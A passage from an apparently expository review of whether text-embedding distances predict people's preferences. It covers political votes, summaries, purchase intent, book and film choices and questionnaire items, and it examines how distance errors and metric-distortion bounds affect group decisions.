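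The correlation of 0.72 probably overestimates the correlation for new participants. It covers all 1,000 ratings in the survey, from 100 people who each rated ten statements. The program had fitted the map to preferences from the same survey, so most of those people's ratings must have helped to shape it. Popular statements could also raise the correlation, as they could for the retrained encoder.

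In the chatbot survey, the projected embedding ranked more triplets correctly than the retrained encoder (76.7% compared with 65.9%), but its similarities tracked the size of the ratings less well. This may be because the program fitted the map to distances, while the correlation uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the projected vectors and so loses any information about preference that length carries. Correlating the ratings with the distances would have tested the model more directly.

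The fitting also makes little use of how strongly people prefer one statement to another. The triplets record only which statement a person rated higher, so a 6 against a 0 counts the same as a 4 against a 3. Blair and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry training separates statements by a margin that grows with the strength of the preference, but training can reflect that strength only indirectly, through how consistently people with similar texts prefer one statement to another.

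### A space of beliefs from Debate.org

Lee and colleagues use votes to retrain the whole encoder, aiming for a single space that covers every subject. They started with debates held on Debate.org between 2007 and 2018 and used GPT-4 to remove titles that don't state a belief, such as those of rap battles. This left 59,986 distinct titles and 40,280 users, with nearly 200,000 votes for or against.

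As described earlier, each vote becomes a sentence that begins "I agree" or "I disagree", and a user's position is the average embedding of their sentences. The researchers trained the encoder on triplets like those in the earlier test. For an anchor that calls abortion morally justified, the positive could be support for same-sex marriage, and the negative could be the view that abortion is not justified. The loss for each triplet was

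max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 5, 0)

where a, p and n are the embeddings of the anchor, the positive and the negative. The loss is zero once the negative lies at least 5 units farther from the anchor than the positive does. Each training run used about 1.35 million triplets.

Triplet accuracy on debates held back from training rose from 37.6% to 67.4%. On the training debates it reached 94.6%, so a lot of what the encoder learned didn't carry over to new subjects. The encoder's correlation with human scores on a standard similarity test fell from 0.877 to 0.718. It could have fallen because similarity of meaning and shared belief require different distances, but a long retraining on one kind of sentence can also damage an encoder.

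The gain in predicting votes on unseen debates was far smaller, from 56.5% to 59.0%. Many of the triplets contrasted a belief with its exact opposite, so an encoder can improve a lot on them by learning to separate the two. Predicting a vote also requires knowing which new belief fits a person's earlier ones. Blair and colleagues found a similar contrast between reversals and votes.

The 2.5-point gain understates the change. Before retraining, the embeddings formed one cluster of "I agree" sentences and one of "I disagree" sentences, whatever the subject. This supports the suspicion that the original encoder was partly predicting whether someone usually votes for motions. After retraining, beliefs about God or abortion still formed two clusters, but each cluster corresponded to a side in the debate and contained both "I agree" and "I disagree" sentences. The score rose from 0.527 to 0.590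 on the measure that gives both sides equal weight.

Predictions were more accurate for users with longer voting records, and better on religion and philosophy than on sport and games. Accuracy was 56.7% when the test users were all left out of the retraining, and 57.4% when the encoder was trained on earlier debates and tested on later ones. Llama 2, a language model from 2023, predicted 53.7% of votes correctly when given users' earlier beliefs, but this is a weak baseline because current models are much stronger.

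For 48 major issues, Lee and colleagues also measured the distance between the average positions of users who said they supported each one and those who said they opposed it. This distance correlated at 0.63 with the gap in support between Republicans and Democrats, so it partly tracks how much an issue divides the parties, though not how strongly any one person feels.

Their most interesting result concerns individual choices. Let d_min be the distance from a user to the nearer of the two sides in a debate, and d_max the distance to the farther one. They define relative dissonance as

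d* = (d_max − d_min) / d_min

When d* is close to 0, users choose the nearer side about half the time. This share rises roughly in a straight line as d* increases, approaching 100% when d* is about 1.5. On this line, an overall accuracy of 59% corresponds to a d* of about 0.27, so in most debates the two sides must be at fairly similar distances from the user. The pattern is the same for Democrats and Republicans, and for Christians and atheists.

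The name comes from the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when new information conflicts with their beliefs. The data don't measure discomfort, and the result doesn't depend on that interpretation. The result does bear on whether utility falls with distance or with its square. Suppose the two sides of one debate lie at 10 and 12 units from a user, and those of another at 30 and 32. The values of d* are 0.2 and 0.07, so the straight line predicts that the user will choose the nearer side about 57% of the time in the first debate and 52% in the second. If utility were minus the distance, the two debates should be equally predictable. If it were minus the squared distance, the second should be more predictable, because the gap in utility is 124 instead of 44. In the Debate.org votes, choices were less predictable at larger distances, and when both sides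 lay about 33 units away on average, distance predicted no better than chance.

A utility that flattens out with distance would fit this pattern better than the squared formula. But a user's position here is an average of about eleven votes, often on unrelated subjects, so a large distance to both sides may mean only that the user has never voted on anything similar. The prediction would then fail for lack of information, whatever the shape of the utility. Votes from a discussion of a single topic could tell these two explanations apart.

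## Does the distance model hold outside political opinion?

Outside politics, researchers have compared distances between texts with people's choices of summaries, books and films, with how likely they say they are to buy a product, and with their answers to questionnaires. Distance tends to track preference better when the options differ in kind, such as a fantasy novel and a self-help book, than when they are opposite answers to one question. None of these studies tests the full distance model, because none represents a person by the embedding of something they wrote about their own preferences.

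### Summaries that stay close to the source

For *SAGE*, a benchmark for measures of text similarity, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) used 64,832 human judgments from OpenAI, in each of which a person compared two summaries of the same Reddit post. They predicted that the person would prefer the summary whose embedding had the higher cosine similarity to the post's embedding. The prediction was right 71.4% of the time with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 66.8% with the weakest of the five encoders tested.

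The same OpenAI encoder scored 62.9% on political votes and ratings, but that task is quite different from comparing summaries, where the anchor is the post and is the same for everyone. If two people disagree about a pair of summaries, the method must be wrong about one person's preference. The method measures a shared standard of quality, which is the valence that the ideal-point formula leaves out. Distance can capture some of that quality only because every good summary should resemble the post.

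Cosine similarity correlates with some aspects of summary quality better than others. People had also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on several aspects. Goel and colleagues report the correlations on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship. Converted back to the usual scale, the correlation between cosine similarity and rating is 0.39 for overall quality, 0.38 for coverage, 0.26 for factual accuracy and 0.19 for coherence. A summary can cover everything in the post and still be muddled or get a fact wrong.

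Length may explain part of the 71.4%. The Levenshtein ratio, which compares two texts by counting the characters one would have to change, picked the preferred summary 61.1% of the time. Because the posts are much longer than the summaries, this ratio depends heavily on the summary's length, so people probably tended to prefer the longer summary. A longer summary can also cover more of the post, which would raise its cosine. Goel and colleagues don't report how often people preferred the longer summary. Closeness to the source also can't be the only standard for a good summary, because an exact copy of the post would score highest.

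### Turning a written answer into a rating

Companies often ask people how likely they are to buy a new product, on a scale from 1 to 5. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the results of 57 such surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 participants in total. They gave a language model a participant's age, income and other details, showed it the product, and had it write a short answer about how likely it was to buy.

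To turn the answer into a rating, they compared its embedding with those of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The probability of rating r is proportional to

cos(t, σᵣ) − minₖ cos(t, σₖ)

where t is the answer, σᵣ is the reference statement for rating r, and the second term is the lowest of the five cosines. They subtract it because a statement that a purchase is very likely and one that it is very unlikely have nearly the same similarity to any given answer. Without the subtraction, all five ratings would come out almost equally probable.

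Suppose an answer has cosines of 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.68 with the statements for ratings 1 to 5. If the cosines are used directly as weights, each rating gets a probability between 18% and 22%, and the average rating is 3.1. If 0.60 is first subtracted from each cosine, the probabilities become 0%, 8%, 20%, 40% and 32%, and the average is 4.0. Both versions rank the five ratings in the same order, but the strength of the simulated customer's interest comes almost entirely from the researchers' choice to subtract.

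When GPT-4o wrote the answers, the average product ratings computed from distance correlated with the human averages at 0.72. Maier and colleagues estimate that this is 90% of the agreement expected between two groups of real participants. But distance had no clear advantage over asking the language model to read the answer and pick a number. Asking for a number reached 85% with GPT-4o and 92% with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 91% for distance with Gemini. On a second question, about the product's relevance, asking for a number did better than distance (91% against 82%).

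With GPT-4o, distance reproduced the spread of human ratings better than the model's own numbers did, scoring 0.88 against 0.72 on a measure where 1 means identical distributions. Matching the human distribution is easier than it sounds, because the average rating was close to 4 in nearly every survey. When Maier and colleagues left out the participants' personal details, Gemini's distributions matched the human ones even better (0.91), but it ranked the products much worse.

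They also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the statements may work less well elsewhere. A language model wrote every answer, so the experiment can't show whether a real customer's words would be close to the rating that customer gives.

### Which book would a reader choose instead?

Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025), in *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data*, asked 9,265 people to choose one of ten books, then removed that book and asked them to choose again. The second choices show which books are substitutes. Participants saw each book's cover, description, reviews, genre and length, with prices and positions on the page set at random. The choices were hypothetical.

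The researchers fitted a model to the first choices only and used it to predict the second ones. In the version based on text, person i's utility for book j is

U = δⱼ + αᵢ · price + γ · position + θᵢ · zⱼ + noise

Here zⱼ is a short list of numerical features obtained by compressing the embedding of the book's reviews, and θᵢ is how much the person likes each feature. No individual's θᵢ is observed, so the model treats tastes as following a bell curve across people and estimates how widely they vary. If tastes for a feature vary a lot, books with similar values of it appeal to the same people, and someone whose chosen book becomes unavailable will tend to choose another of those books.

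The formula has separate terms for a book's general appeal (δⱼ), which captures its popularity, and for its price. Without the text term, the model predicts that people who lose their first choice will divide among the other books roughly in proportion to those books' popularity. This prediction provides the popularity baseline that Blair and colleagues' tests lack. Embeddings of the reviews reduced the error in predicted second choices by 23% relative to this baseline, compared with 11.7% for conventional attributes such as page count and year of publication, and 4.3% for embeddings of the titles alone.

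For people whose first choice was the self-help book *Dopamine Detox*, the most common second choices were:

| Second choice | Actual | Predicted from popularity | Predicted with reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't Believe Everything You Think* (self-help) | 35.3% | 14.3% | 26.6% |
| *The Art of Letting Go* (self-help) | 24.9% | 10.6% | 16.9% |
| *Please Tell Me* (mystery) | 11.2% | 17.1% | 13.4% |
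| *The Inmate* (mystery) | 9.4% | 14.7% | 12.3% |

The text moves the predictions in the right direction but not far enough. For one fantasy novel, it hardly helped. The most common second choice was another book in the same series, which 27.5% of people chose. The model ranked three mysteries and another fantasy novel above it, even though the two books in the series are close together in the embedding space.

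Christensen and Compiani (2026), in *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals*, explain that this can happen because embeddings only imperfectly capture what readers care about. When they capture it poorly, the fitting procedure estimates little variation in taste along them, and the predictions move back towards favouring popular books. The uncorrected model identified the closest substitute for four of the ten books. For three of the others, it wrongly named *Please Tell Me*, the most popular book in the experiment.

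Their correction adjusts the model's predictions without changing the embeddings. It measures where the model fails to fit the first choices, estimates how those failures would distort the predictions, and corrects for the distortion. The predicted closest substitute was then right for seven of the ten books, up from four, and the fantasy novel was among the seven. Ten books give only a rough estimate of the benefit, but the result suggests that a weak prediction from embeddings can be partly due to the model that uses them.

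The choice of formula matters too. In an earlier version of the study, Compiani and colleagues tried a model in which the link between two products depended directly on the distance between their embeddings. It did worse than the model above, even when they used distances in conventional attributes instead, so the text was not the cause.

The researchers then applied their main method to 40 categories of products on Amazon, from tea to tablets. Embeddings of text or images improved the fit in every category. The estimated share of buyers who would switch to a product's closest substitute rose from 22% to 47% on average. The researchers had no data on buyers' second choices to check these estimates against, and they kept the best-fitting of many specifications in each category, which makes some improvement likely even by chance.

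### From film titles to viewing habits

A recommendation system uses a record of what each person has watched or bought to predict what else they will want. In *Language Representations Can be What Recommenders Need*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how well embeddings of titles alone can do this. They represented each user by the average embedding of the items in their history and recommended the items whose embeddings had the highest cosine similarity to that average. They then added a linear map, shared by users and items, and trained it on users' histories. The map is much like the one Blair and colleagues fitted to votes.

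The table gives the share of users who were recommended at least one item that the researchers had held back from their history. LightGCN is a standard recommendation system that learns from behaviour and ignores the text.

| Method | Films and TV | Video games | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title embeddings, unmodified | 29.2% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Title embeddings, linear map | 52.0% | 29.3% | 33.6% |
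| LightGCN | 44.0% | 22.8% | 34.9% |

The unmodified embeddings already group some films as viewers do. Superhero and monster films, for example, lie close together both before and after the mapping. Films with gay themes are scattered before the mapping and close together only after it, because their titles and plots have little in common but they share an audience. So even where the options differ in kind, the unmodified embeddings don't always group them by the kinds that matter to viewers.

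Some of the gain from the map could come from popularity, as with the map fitted to votes. But LightGCN can also learn popularity, and the mapped titles outperform it on films and games.

A title such as *Castlevania* gives very little information about a game, so much of what is useful must come from what the encoder learned about the game in training. Newer language models have learned more of this information. With a linear map, embeddings from BERT, a model from 2018, identified 4.2% of the films and programmes that users went on to choose, while those from Llama 2 identified 10.3%. Newer encoders had no clear advantage in the political tests, but those tests used unmodified embeddings.

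These data are also easy for a distance model to fit. They record what people bought or watched, so a film that someone hated counts the same as one they loved. During training, the wrong answers are random items from the rest of the catalogue. Most of these differ in obvious ways from what the user chose, so the model seldom has to separate a good thriller from a bad one.

### Questionnaire items that mean the opposite

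Agreeing with a reverse-keyed item indicates less of the trait being measured. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* distinguishes two common ways of writing such an item. For example, a writer can reverse "I am happy" by negating it ("I am not happy") or by replacing the adjective with its opposite ("I am sad").

Ordinary encoders give an item and its reversal a positive cosine, although people's answers to the two are negatively correlated. Rescaling cannot fix this error, because lowering all the cosines enough to make these negative would also make those of many unrelated pairs negative. Someone could flip the signs by hand, but they would first have to decide which items are reversed, which is the information the embedding was supposed to supply.

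People treat such items as opposites, though not perfectly. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* reports correlations between answers to items about fatigue. They are all positive, which implies that the answers to reversed items had been flipped first. Pairs with the same content but opposite wording have an average correlation of 0.63, while pairs worded in the same direction about slightly different aspects of fatigue average 0.65. If the direction of the wording made no difference, the pairs with the same content should have a clearly higher average. Some reversals are also inexact, since someone who is "not very happy" may be miserable or just neutral.

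Training can supply the missing sign. In *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, Hommel and Arslan fine-tuned a language model called SurveyBot3000 to do this, and they report that it accurately predicts the correlations between items from their wording alone. The study is a registered report, so reviewers assessed the plan before the results were known, which makes it harder to choose an analysis because it gives favorable results.

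A space of this kind would give distance a definite meaning. Suppose the cosine between every two items equals the correlation r between people's answers to them. The squared distance is then

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2r

The squared distance between two items is also the average squared difference between people's answers to them, once each item's answers are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.8 for items that correlate at 0.6 and 3.2 for items that correlate at −0.6. Distance would then measure how differently people respond to the two items, which ordinary embeddings don't guarantee.

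But standardising the answers removes information about how popular each item is. Nearly everyone would accept "I sometimes feel sad" and few would accept "I feel sad every day", yet answers to the two could be strongly correlated, because the people who come closest to accepting the second also agree most firmly with the first. The small distance between the items would show that the same people score relatively high on both, but predicting approval requires knowing whether someone who accepts the first will also accept the second.

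More recent work predicts answers without using distance. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the answers of 816 people to a standard personality questionnaire and had the models answer nine other questionnaires as those people. The correlations between questionnaires in the simulated answers accounted for more than 89% of the variation in the human correlations, clearly better than predictions from semantic similarity. A model could get these correlations between whole questionnaires right and still often be wrong about an individual's answers.

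### Is it enough that the options differ in kind?

Encoders make almost no mistakes when one text has the same meaning as the anchor and the other is about something else. *Neural Embeddings for Text* (Vasilyev and Bohannon, 2022) formed 24.5 million triplets from pairs of paraphrased sentences, using a sentence from a different pair as the wrong answer. The encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 misranked about 7 per 100,000. The same encoder misranked 42% on political votes and ratings, and 92% on reworded and reversed opinions.

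There is strong evidence that distance handles direction poorly, since the weakness appears in three unrelated settings: opinions, questionnaire items and statements about buying a product. How well it handles quantity is less clear. The reference statements for purchase intent differ only in degree, and distance could put products in roughly the right order. But the differences in cosine were so small that the researchers had to stretch them, and they also tuned the statements to fit.

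Quality is a partial exception to the pattern. Distance predicts fairly well which summary people prefer, but only because there is a source text to compare it with, and it does less well on aspects of quality other than coverage. A novel or a policy proposal has no such source text. Compiani and colleagues' model has separate terms for general appeal and price, so their results don't show whether embeddings could have captured either. Reviews do sometimes mention value for money, and the researchers warn that this could be a problem when using the model to predict the effect of a price change.

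A difference in kind is also not enough for distance to work well. For films, games and books, the unmodified embeddings accounted for half or more of the linear map's success, but the rest had to come from data on people's behaviour. Similarity was more weakly correlated with ratings in Blair and colleagues' survey on chatbots, a topic that doesn't divide people into two obvious sides, than in either survey on abortion.

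The comparison between domains is also loose. The studies measure success differently, and their alternatives aren't equally hard to tell apart. A random book from a large catalogue is easier to rule out than a second statement about the same policy. Even within politics, one encoder's accuracy ranged from 55.5% to 81.1% across datasets. A better test, which none of these studies includes, would stay in one domain and vary one thing at a time, for example by offering people pairs of books that differ only in genre, only in price or only in writing quality.

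### Can a space fitted in one domain work in another?

Sheng and colleagues provide the best evidence that it can, at least between neighbouring domains. They trained a more elaborate version of their system, with a small neural network in place of the linear map, on Amazon data about books, films and games. Then, without further training, they applied it to three datasets with entirely different users and items. The figures are the average share of a user's held-back items that appeared among the recommendations:

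| New dataset | Transferred system | LightGCN, trained on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial and scientific products | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| MovieLens (films) | 14.9% | 20.2% |
| Book Crossing (books) | 6.6% | 6.3% |

Transfer worked better between similar subjects. On Book Crossing, a system trained only on Amazon's books found 6.5% of the items, compared with 4.7% for one trained on films and 4.1% for one trained on games. The system trained on films likewise did best on MovieLens. On industrial products, all three systems did about equally well.

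These results probably overstate how much the fitted space contributes. The system still needs the new users' histories to place each user and to share information between users with items in common. Sheng and colleagues also don't report how the unmodified embeddings perform on the new datasets, so some of the success may not come from the training on Amazon data.

The other studies mostly fit their methods to each domain. Compiani and colleagues compress the embeddings separately for each category, and the most useful kind of data varied unpredictably. Product titles worked best for underwear, for example, and images for Xbox games. Maier and colleagues wrote new reference statements when they asked about a product's relevance instead of about buying it.

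Moving from one recommendation dataset to another also keeps the task the same, since the system always has to work out which things appeal to the same people. None of these studies fits a space to purchases and tests it on opinions, or the reverse. In the closest thing to such a test, the encoder that Ghafouri and colleagues trained on debates, where every argument is for or against a claim, did much worse on the chatbot survey than the encoder they started from.

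## What happens to group decisions when the distances are wrong, and what can replace them?

Triplet accuracy measures how well distance predicts one person's choice between two statements. A group procedure adds up distances across many people before it chooses, so it can choose the wrong statement even when the distances rank the statements correctly for each person.

### How bad can the chosen option be?

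Suppose a program chooses the option with the lowest average estimated distance to the participants, and every estimate is within e of the true distance. The estimated average D̂(x) of an option x is then also within e of its true average D(x). Let w be the option the program chooses and b the option that is really best. Then

D(w) ≤ D̂(w) + e ≤ D̂(b) + e ≤ D(b) + 2e

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because w has the lowest estimate. The group therefore loses at most 2e per person. It loses that much only if, for every person, the estimate is too low by e for w and too high by e for b.

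The bound is useful only when 2e is small compared with the differences between options. In the legal/illegal example, the encoder gives a distance of 0.51 for the reversed text and 0.60 for the reworded one. If the true distances are on the same scale and the reworded text is in fact nearer, at least one of these figures is off by 0.045 or more. The bound then allows a loss of at least 0.09, which is as large as the gap between the two figures.

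Now take five people and two options:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, true distance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| B, true distance | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| B, estimated distance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Option A is better, with a total distance of 11 from the group, compared with 13 for B. B shares wording with the first three people, and the encoder places it one unit too close to each of them. If the estimates for A are correct, B wins with an estimated total of 10 to A's 11. The group then loses 0.4 per person, well within the bound of 2.

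The encoder still ranks the options correctly for all five people, since the first three remain closer to A (a distance of 1 against 2). Its triplet accuracy is therefore 100%, and a majority vote based on its rankings would choose A by three to two. The mistake comes entirely from the sizes of the distances, which triplet accuracy does not measure.

### Errors that favour one side

If the errors were independent and averaged zero, a larger group would help. Suppose the error in each estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With five people, the error in the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(2/5), or 0.63. The true difference is 0.4, so the program chooses B about 26% of the time. With 100 people in the same proportions, the standard deviation falls to 0.14 and the program chooses B about 0.2% of the time.

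The error in the table doesn't shrink in this way. It favours B by one unit for three-fifths of the group, so it averages 0.6 per member whatever the group's size. Since 0.6 is more than 0.4, B always wins. Errors of this kind are likely with text embeddings, because a single encoder places everyone's text, and people on the same side often use the same words. A participant who understood the procedure could exploit this by writing a minority demand in the majority's vocabulary.

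The more statements a system chooses from, the more it tends to overestimate the winner. Suppose ten statements are equally good and their estimated averages have independent errors with a standard deviation of s. The statement with the largest error in its favour wins, and on average it looks 1.5s better than it is. With 1,000 statements, it looks 3.2s better. Having a language model write more candidates may produce a better statement, but it also makes the encoder more likely to overrate one of them by a large amount.

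The effect of an error also depends on the group's aim. Blair and colleagues suggest using distances to choose several statements that minimise either the total distance from people to their nearest statement or the largest of those distances. If the group chooses only one statement using the true distances above, the first aim favours A and the second favours B, because the farthest person is at distance 3 from B and 4 from A. The 2e bound holds for both aims. But the largest distance can depend on a single person, so random errors don't cancel out as they do in a total.

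### What rankings can guarantee without an encoder

A group can also choose from people's rankings alone. Research on metric distortion asks how much it can lose by doing so. The theory assumes that people and options are points in some space, that everyone ranks the options from nearest to farthest, and that a good option has a low average distance. Nobody needs to know the distances. As Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) explain in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, the distortion of a choice is the largest possible value of

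average distance to the chosen option / average distance to the best option

over all distances that fit the rankings.

With two options, a majority vote has a distortion of at most 3. Suppose at least half of the voters prefer A to B. For a voter v who prefers A, the triangle inequality gives

d(A, B) ≤ d(v, A) + d(v, B) ≤ 2d(v, B)

Choosing A instead of B adds at most d(A, B) to each B supporter's distance from the outcome. If we pair each B supporter with a different A supporter, this extra distance is at most twice the A supporter's distance to B. Across all pairs, the extra distance is at most twice the total distance to B, so the total distance to A is at most three times the total distance to B.

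No rule that always names a definite winner can do better. Suppose the vote is tied and the rule picks A. A's supporters might be halfway between the options, at distance 1 from each, while B's supporters are exactly at B, at distance 2 from A. The average distance is then 1.5 to A and 0.5 to B. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected distance of 1, which reduces the ratio from 3 to 2.

With more than two options, a simple rule called Plurality Veto also achieves 3. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns removing a point from whichever remaining option they like least, and an option drops out when it has no points left. The last one to drop out wins.

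The best guarantees now known are:

| Type of rule | Lowest distortion it can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Names one winner | 3 |
| Draws the winner by lottery | Between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |
| Draws the winner from only two options | At least 2.33, and slightly below 3 |

The figure of 2.1248 comes from *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026). Lotteries of this kind can give a chance of winning to options that most voters find unacceptable, and they are hard to explain. Seddighin and Seddighin therefore studied lotteries between two options. They proved that one with a distortion below 3 always exists, but the bound they proved is only barely below 3. If half of the voters share a favourite, the bound falls to 7/3.

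If the best option has an average distance of D, choosing by rankings guarantees an average distance of at most 3D, and choosing by estimated distances guarantees at most D + 2e. The estimates have the better guarantee when e is less than D. In the five-person example, D is 2.2 and e is 1, so the limits are 6.6 for rankings and 4.2 for estimates. The rankings still lead to the right choice in that example and the estimates don't, which is possible because the limits describe only the worst case. The estimates' guarantee also depends on e, which nobody has measured for a text encoder, whereas the factor of 3 requires no measurement.

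The factor of 3 does depend on the triangle inequality. If people's dissatisfaction grows with the square of distance, as in the ideal-point model, the tied vote above gives averages of 2.5 and 0.5, a ratio of 5. The theory also adds up distances across people, so it still assumes that a unit of distance means the same for everyone. Finally, the rankings must come from the people. If an encoder produces the rankings, the guarantee applies to the encoder's predictions of their preferences.

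### Guarantees that use the positions of the texts

In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) represent each person and each option by an embedding, a list of d non-negative numbers that add up to 1. They assume that a person's utility for an option is the inner product of the two lists. The voting rule uses the options' embeddings and people's rankings of the options, but not the people's embeddings or utilities. Distortion is now the highest possible total utility divided by the total that the rule achieves.

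One of their rules finds, for each of the d coordinates, the option with the highest value. This leaves at most d options, and the one that most people rank first among these wins. The proof that this can't go arbitrarily wrong is short:

- A person's largest coordinate is at least 1/d, because the d coordinates add up to 1.
- The option that is highest on that coordinate also has at least 1/d there, because the model assumes that each person's list is a weighted average of the options' lists.
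- The person's favourite among the remaining options therefore gives them a utility of at least 1/d².
- The winner is the favourite of at least n/d of the n people, so total utility is at least n/d³.

No option can give a total above n, so the distortion is at most d³. This is a weak guarantee, since d³ is 8,000 in 20 dimensions. No rule that names a single winner can guarantee a distortion that grows more slowly than d². A lottery can do far better, and the paper's best one has a distortion of at most 2√d, or about 9 in 20 dimensions.

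These figures don't depend on the number of options, which is useful when the options are texts, because a language model can always write another variant of a statement and many older guarantees for utilities weaken with each one. But a distortion of 9 here isn't comparable to the 3 for distances. If two options give average utilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the ratio is 2. If we instead measure how far each falls short of 1, the shortfalls are 0.98 and 0.99, and the ratio is only 1.01.

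Ge and colleagues tried their rules on the first of the two abortion surveys that Blair and colleagues used. They embedded the statements, reduced the number of dimensions, and calculated the worst distortion that any utilities consistent with people's rankings could produce. Rules optimised for these particular rankings did best. The worst-case distortion fell as the number of dimensions rose, even though the theoretical limits rise. Ge and colleagues infer that using rankings instead of utilities matters less in practice as dimensions are added. They assume that utility is linear in the encoder's coordinates, so their calculation can't show whether the encoder put the statements in the right places.

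### Do better distances find better groups?

Many procedures use distance to decide who belongs together before they choose anything. Blair and colleagues point out that an organiser could use such groups to mix opinions within discussion rooms, or to make sure that every large group has a statement that represents it. Their clustering test on the Remesh discussions comes closest to this use. The table gives people's extra approval for comments from their own cluster in percentage points, averaged over runs with 3, 5, 8 and 10 clusters:

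| Topic | Unmodified | Retrained | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus protests | 8.4 | 10.3 | 10.7 |
| Foreign intervention | 5.6 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Right to assemble | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Average | 5.6 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The 95% confidence interval for the improvement from retraining runs from 0.4 to 1.8 points, while the one for projection includes zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the 12 combinations of topic and number of clusters as separate observations, although there are only three topics and the same people's votes are reused in all four combinations for each topic. Retraining did, however, improve the average on every topic.

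The projected embedding was much less stable. On foreign intervention, the difference was 10.1 points with three clusters and 11.4 with five, but 0.7 with eight and 2.6 with ten. An organiser who chose eight clusters would have learned almost nothing about approval from the groups. This is disappointing because the projection was fitted to votes from the same discussions, including votes by many of the same people.

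Even the largest of these differences is small for a procedure that treats a cluster as a group with shared preferences. A difference of 6.7 points means that if 60% of people approve a typical comment from their own cluster, about 53% approve one from another cluster. Most people approved most comments on the right to assemble, so there was little disagreement for any clustering to find.

### Asking people directly

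The most obvious alternative to inferring people's preferences from distances is to ask them. But people can't read every statement, let alone every statement that a language model could write. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, work out how many questions are enough.

They define common ground using a veto that gets stronger as a group gets larger. A group can block a statement if its share of the population and the share of all statements that every member prefers to the blocked one add up to more than 100%. So even 30% of the people can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the statements to it. In the five-person example, the first three people are 60% of the population and prefer A, which is half of the statements, to B. Those shares add up to 110%, so they can block B. The other two people can't block A because their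 shares add up to only 90%. This definition uses only rankings, so the encoder's error about B doesn't affect the result.

Finding a statement that no group can block may take too many questions, so Chooi and colleagues allow a tolerance ε, which raises the total a group needs to block a statement to 100% plus ε. Their method draws random statements and asks randomly chosen people which statement in a set they like least. It needs roughly 1/ε² statements and as many answers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method always works with substantially fewer. A tolerance of 10% therefore takes on the order of 100 answers, and 5% on the order of 400, however large the population. But to name the worst of 100 statements, a person has to read all 100. Comparing two statements at a time may be easier, but with 100 people and 100 statements it takes on the order of 10,000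 comparisons.

The result also depends on where the statements come from. If a language model writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults a minority 1% of the time, even a small minority can block the insult, because its members prefer 99% of the alternatives. If the model mostly wrote insults, the same minority might be unable to block any of them. Chooi and colleagues tested their method on preferences that ChatGPT produced for imaginary people, so they haven't shown how well it works when real participants get tired or answer carelessly.

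### Predicting what people would answer

A language model can read a participant's text and a new statement together and predict a rating. PROSE, the program from Boehmer and colleagues, does this with GPT-4o. This takes more computation than measuring distance. With 1,000 people and 1,000 statements, an encoder processes 2,000 texts, while a model that rates every pair makes a million predictions.

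Boehmer and colleagues also show that their guarantee of fair representation weakens gradually as prediction errors grow. With perfect predictions, no group large enough to deserve a statement can find one that all its members rate at or above some level while they all rate their assigned statements below it. With imperfect predictions, the guarantee rules this out only for groups that are larger by some factor and whose assigned statements fall short by some extra amount. For example, a group might need 15 members instead of 10 to be covered, and on a scale from 1 to 6 they might have to rate the alternative 6 and their assigned statements no higher than 4. The program doesn't need the size of the errors as an input. But like the 2e bound, the guarantee assumes a limit on every error, and an organiser can't learn that limit from it.

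Some systems learn from each participant's votes as well as their words. Remesh fills in missing votes with a method that combines language models and patterns in past votes. Its reported accuracy is 75% to 80% (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025, *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, published in a journal in 2026 as *AI-enhanced deliberative democracy and the future of the collective will*). This is not directly comparable to the 65% of the best unmodified encoder, because Remesh predicts single votes rather than choices between two statements. In the discussion of the right to assemble, people approved at least three-quarters of the comments, so a program that always predicted "agree" would have scored about 75% there.

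Other approaches use a language model as a fuller stand-in for the participant. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) fine-tunes models to act for individual people in seeking consensus. Carter Blair and Kate Larson, in *Generating fair consensus statements with social choice on token-level MDPs* (2025), use likelihood as utility. They treat a statement as suiting a participant if a model that represents them would probably have written it. This gives every word a score as the statement is written, so a program can steer the text towards whoever is worst off. But likelihood, like distance, also depends on things other than preference. If each word has a probability of 0.2, a ten-word statement has a log-likelihood of −16 and a twenty-word one −32, so without a correction for length the longer statement looks twice as bad. A model that has learned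 how someone writes may also give high scores to that person's favourite phrases, whatever the statement proposes.

Gili Rusak, Benjamin Manning and John Horton (2025) use a language model to convert people's free-text descriptions of their tastes into numerical utilities. These utilities still can't be reliably compared between people, because a model may assign larger numbers to someone who writes more emphatically.

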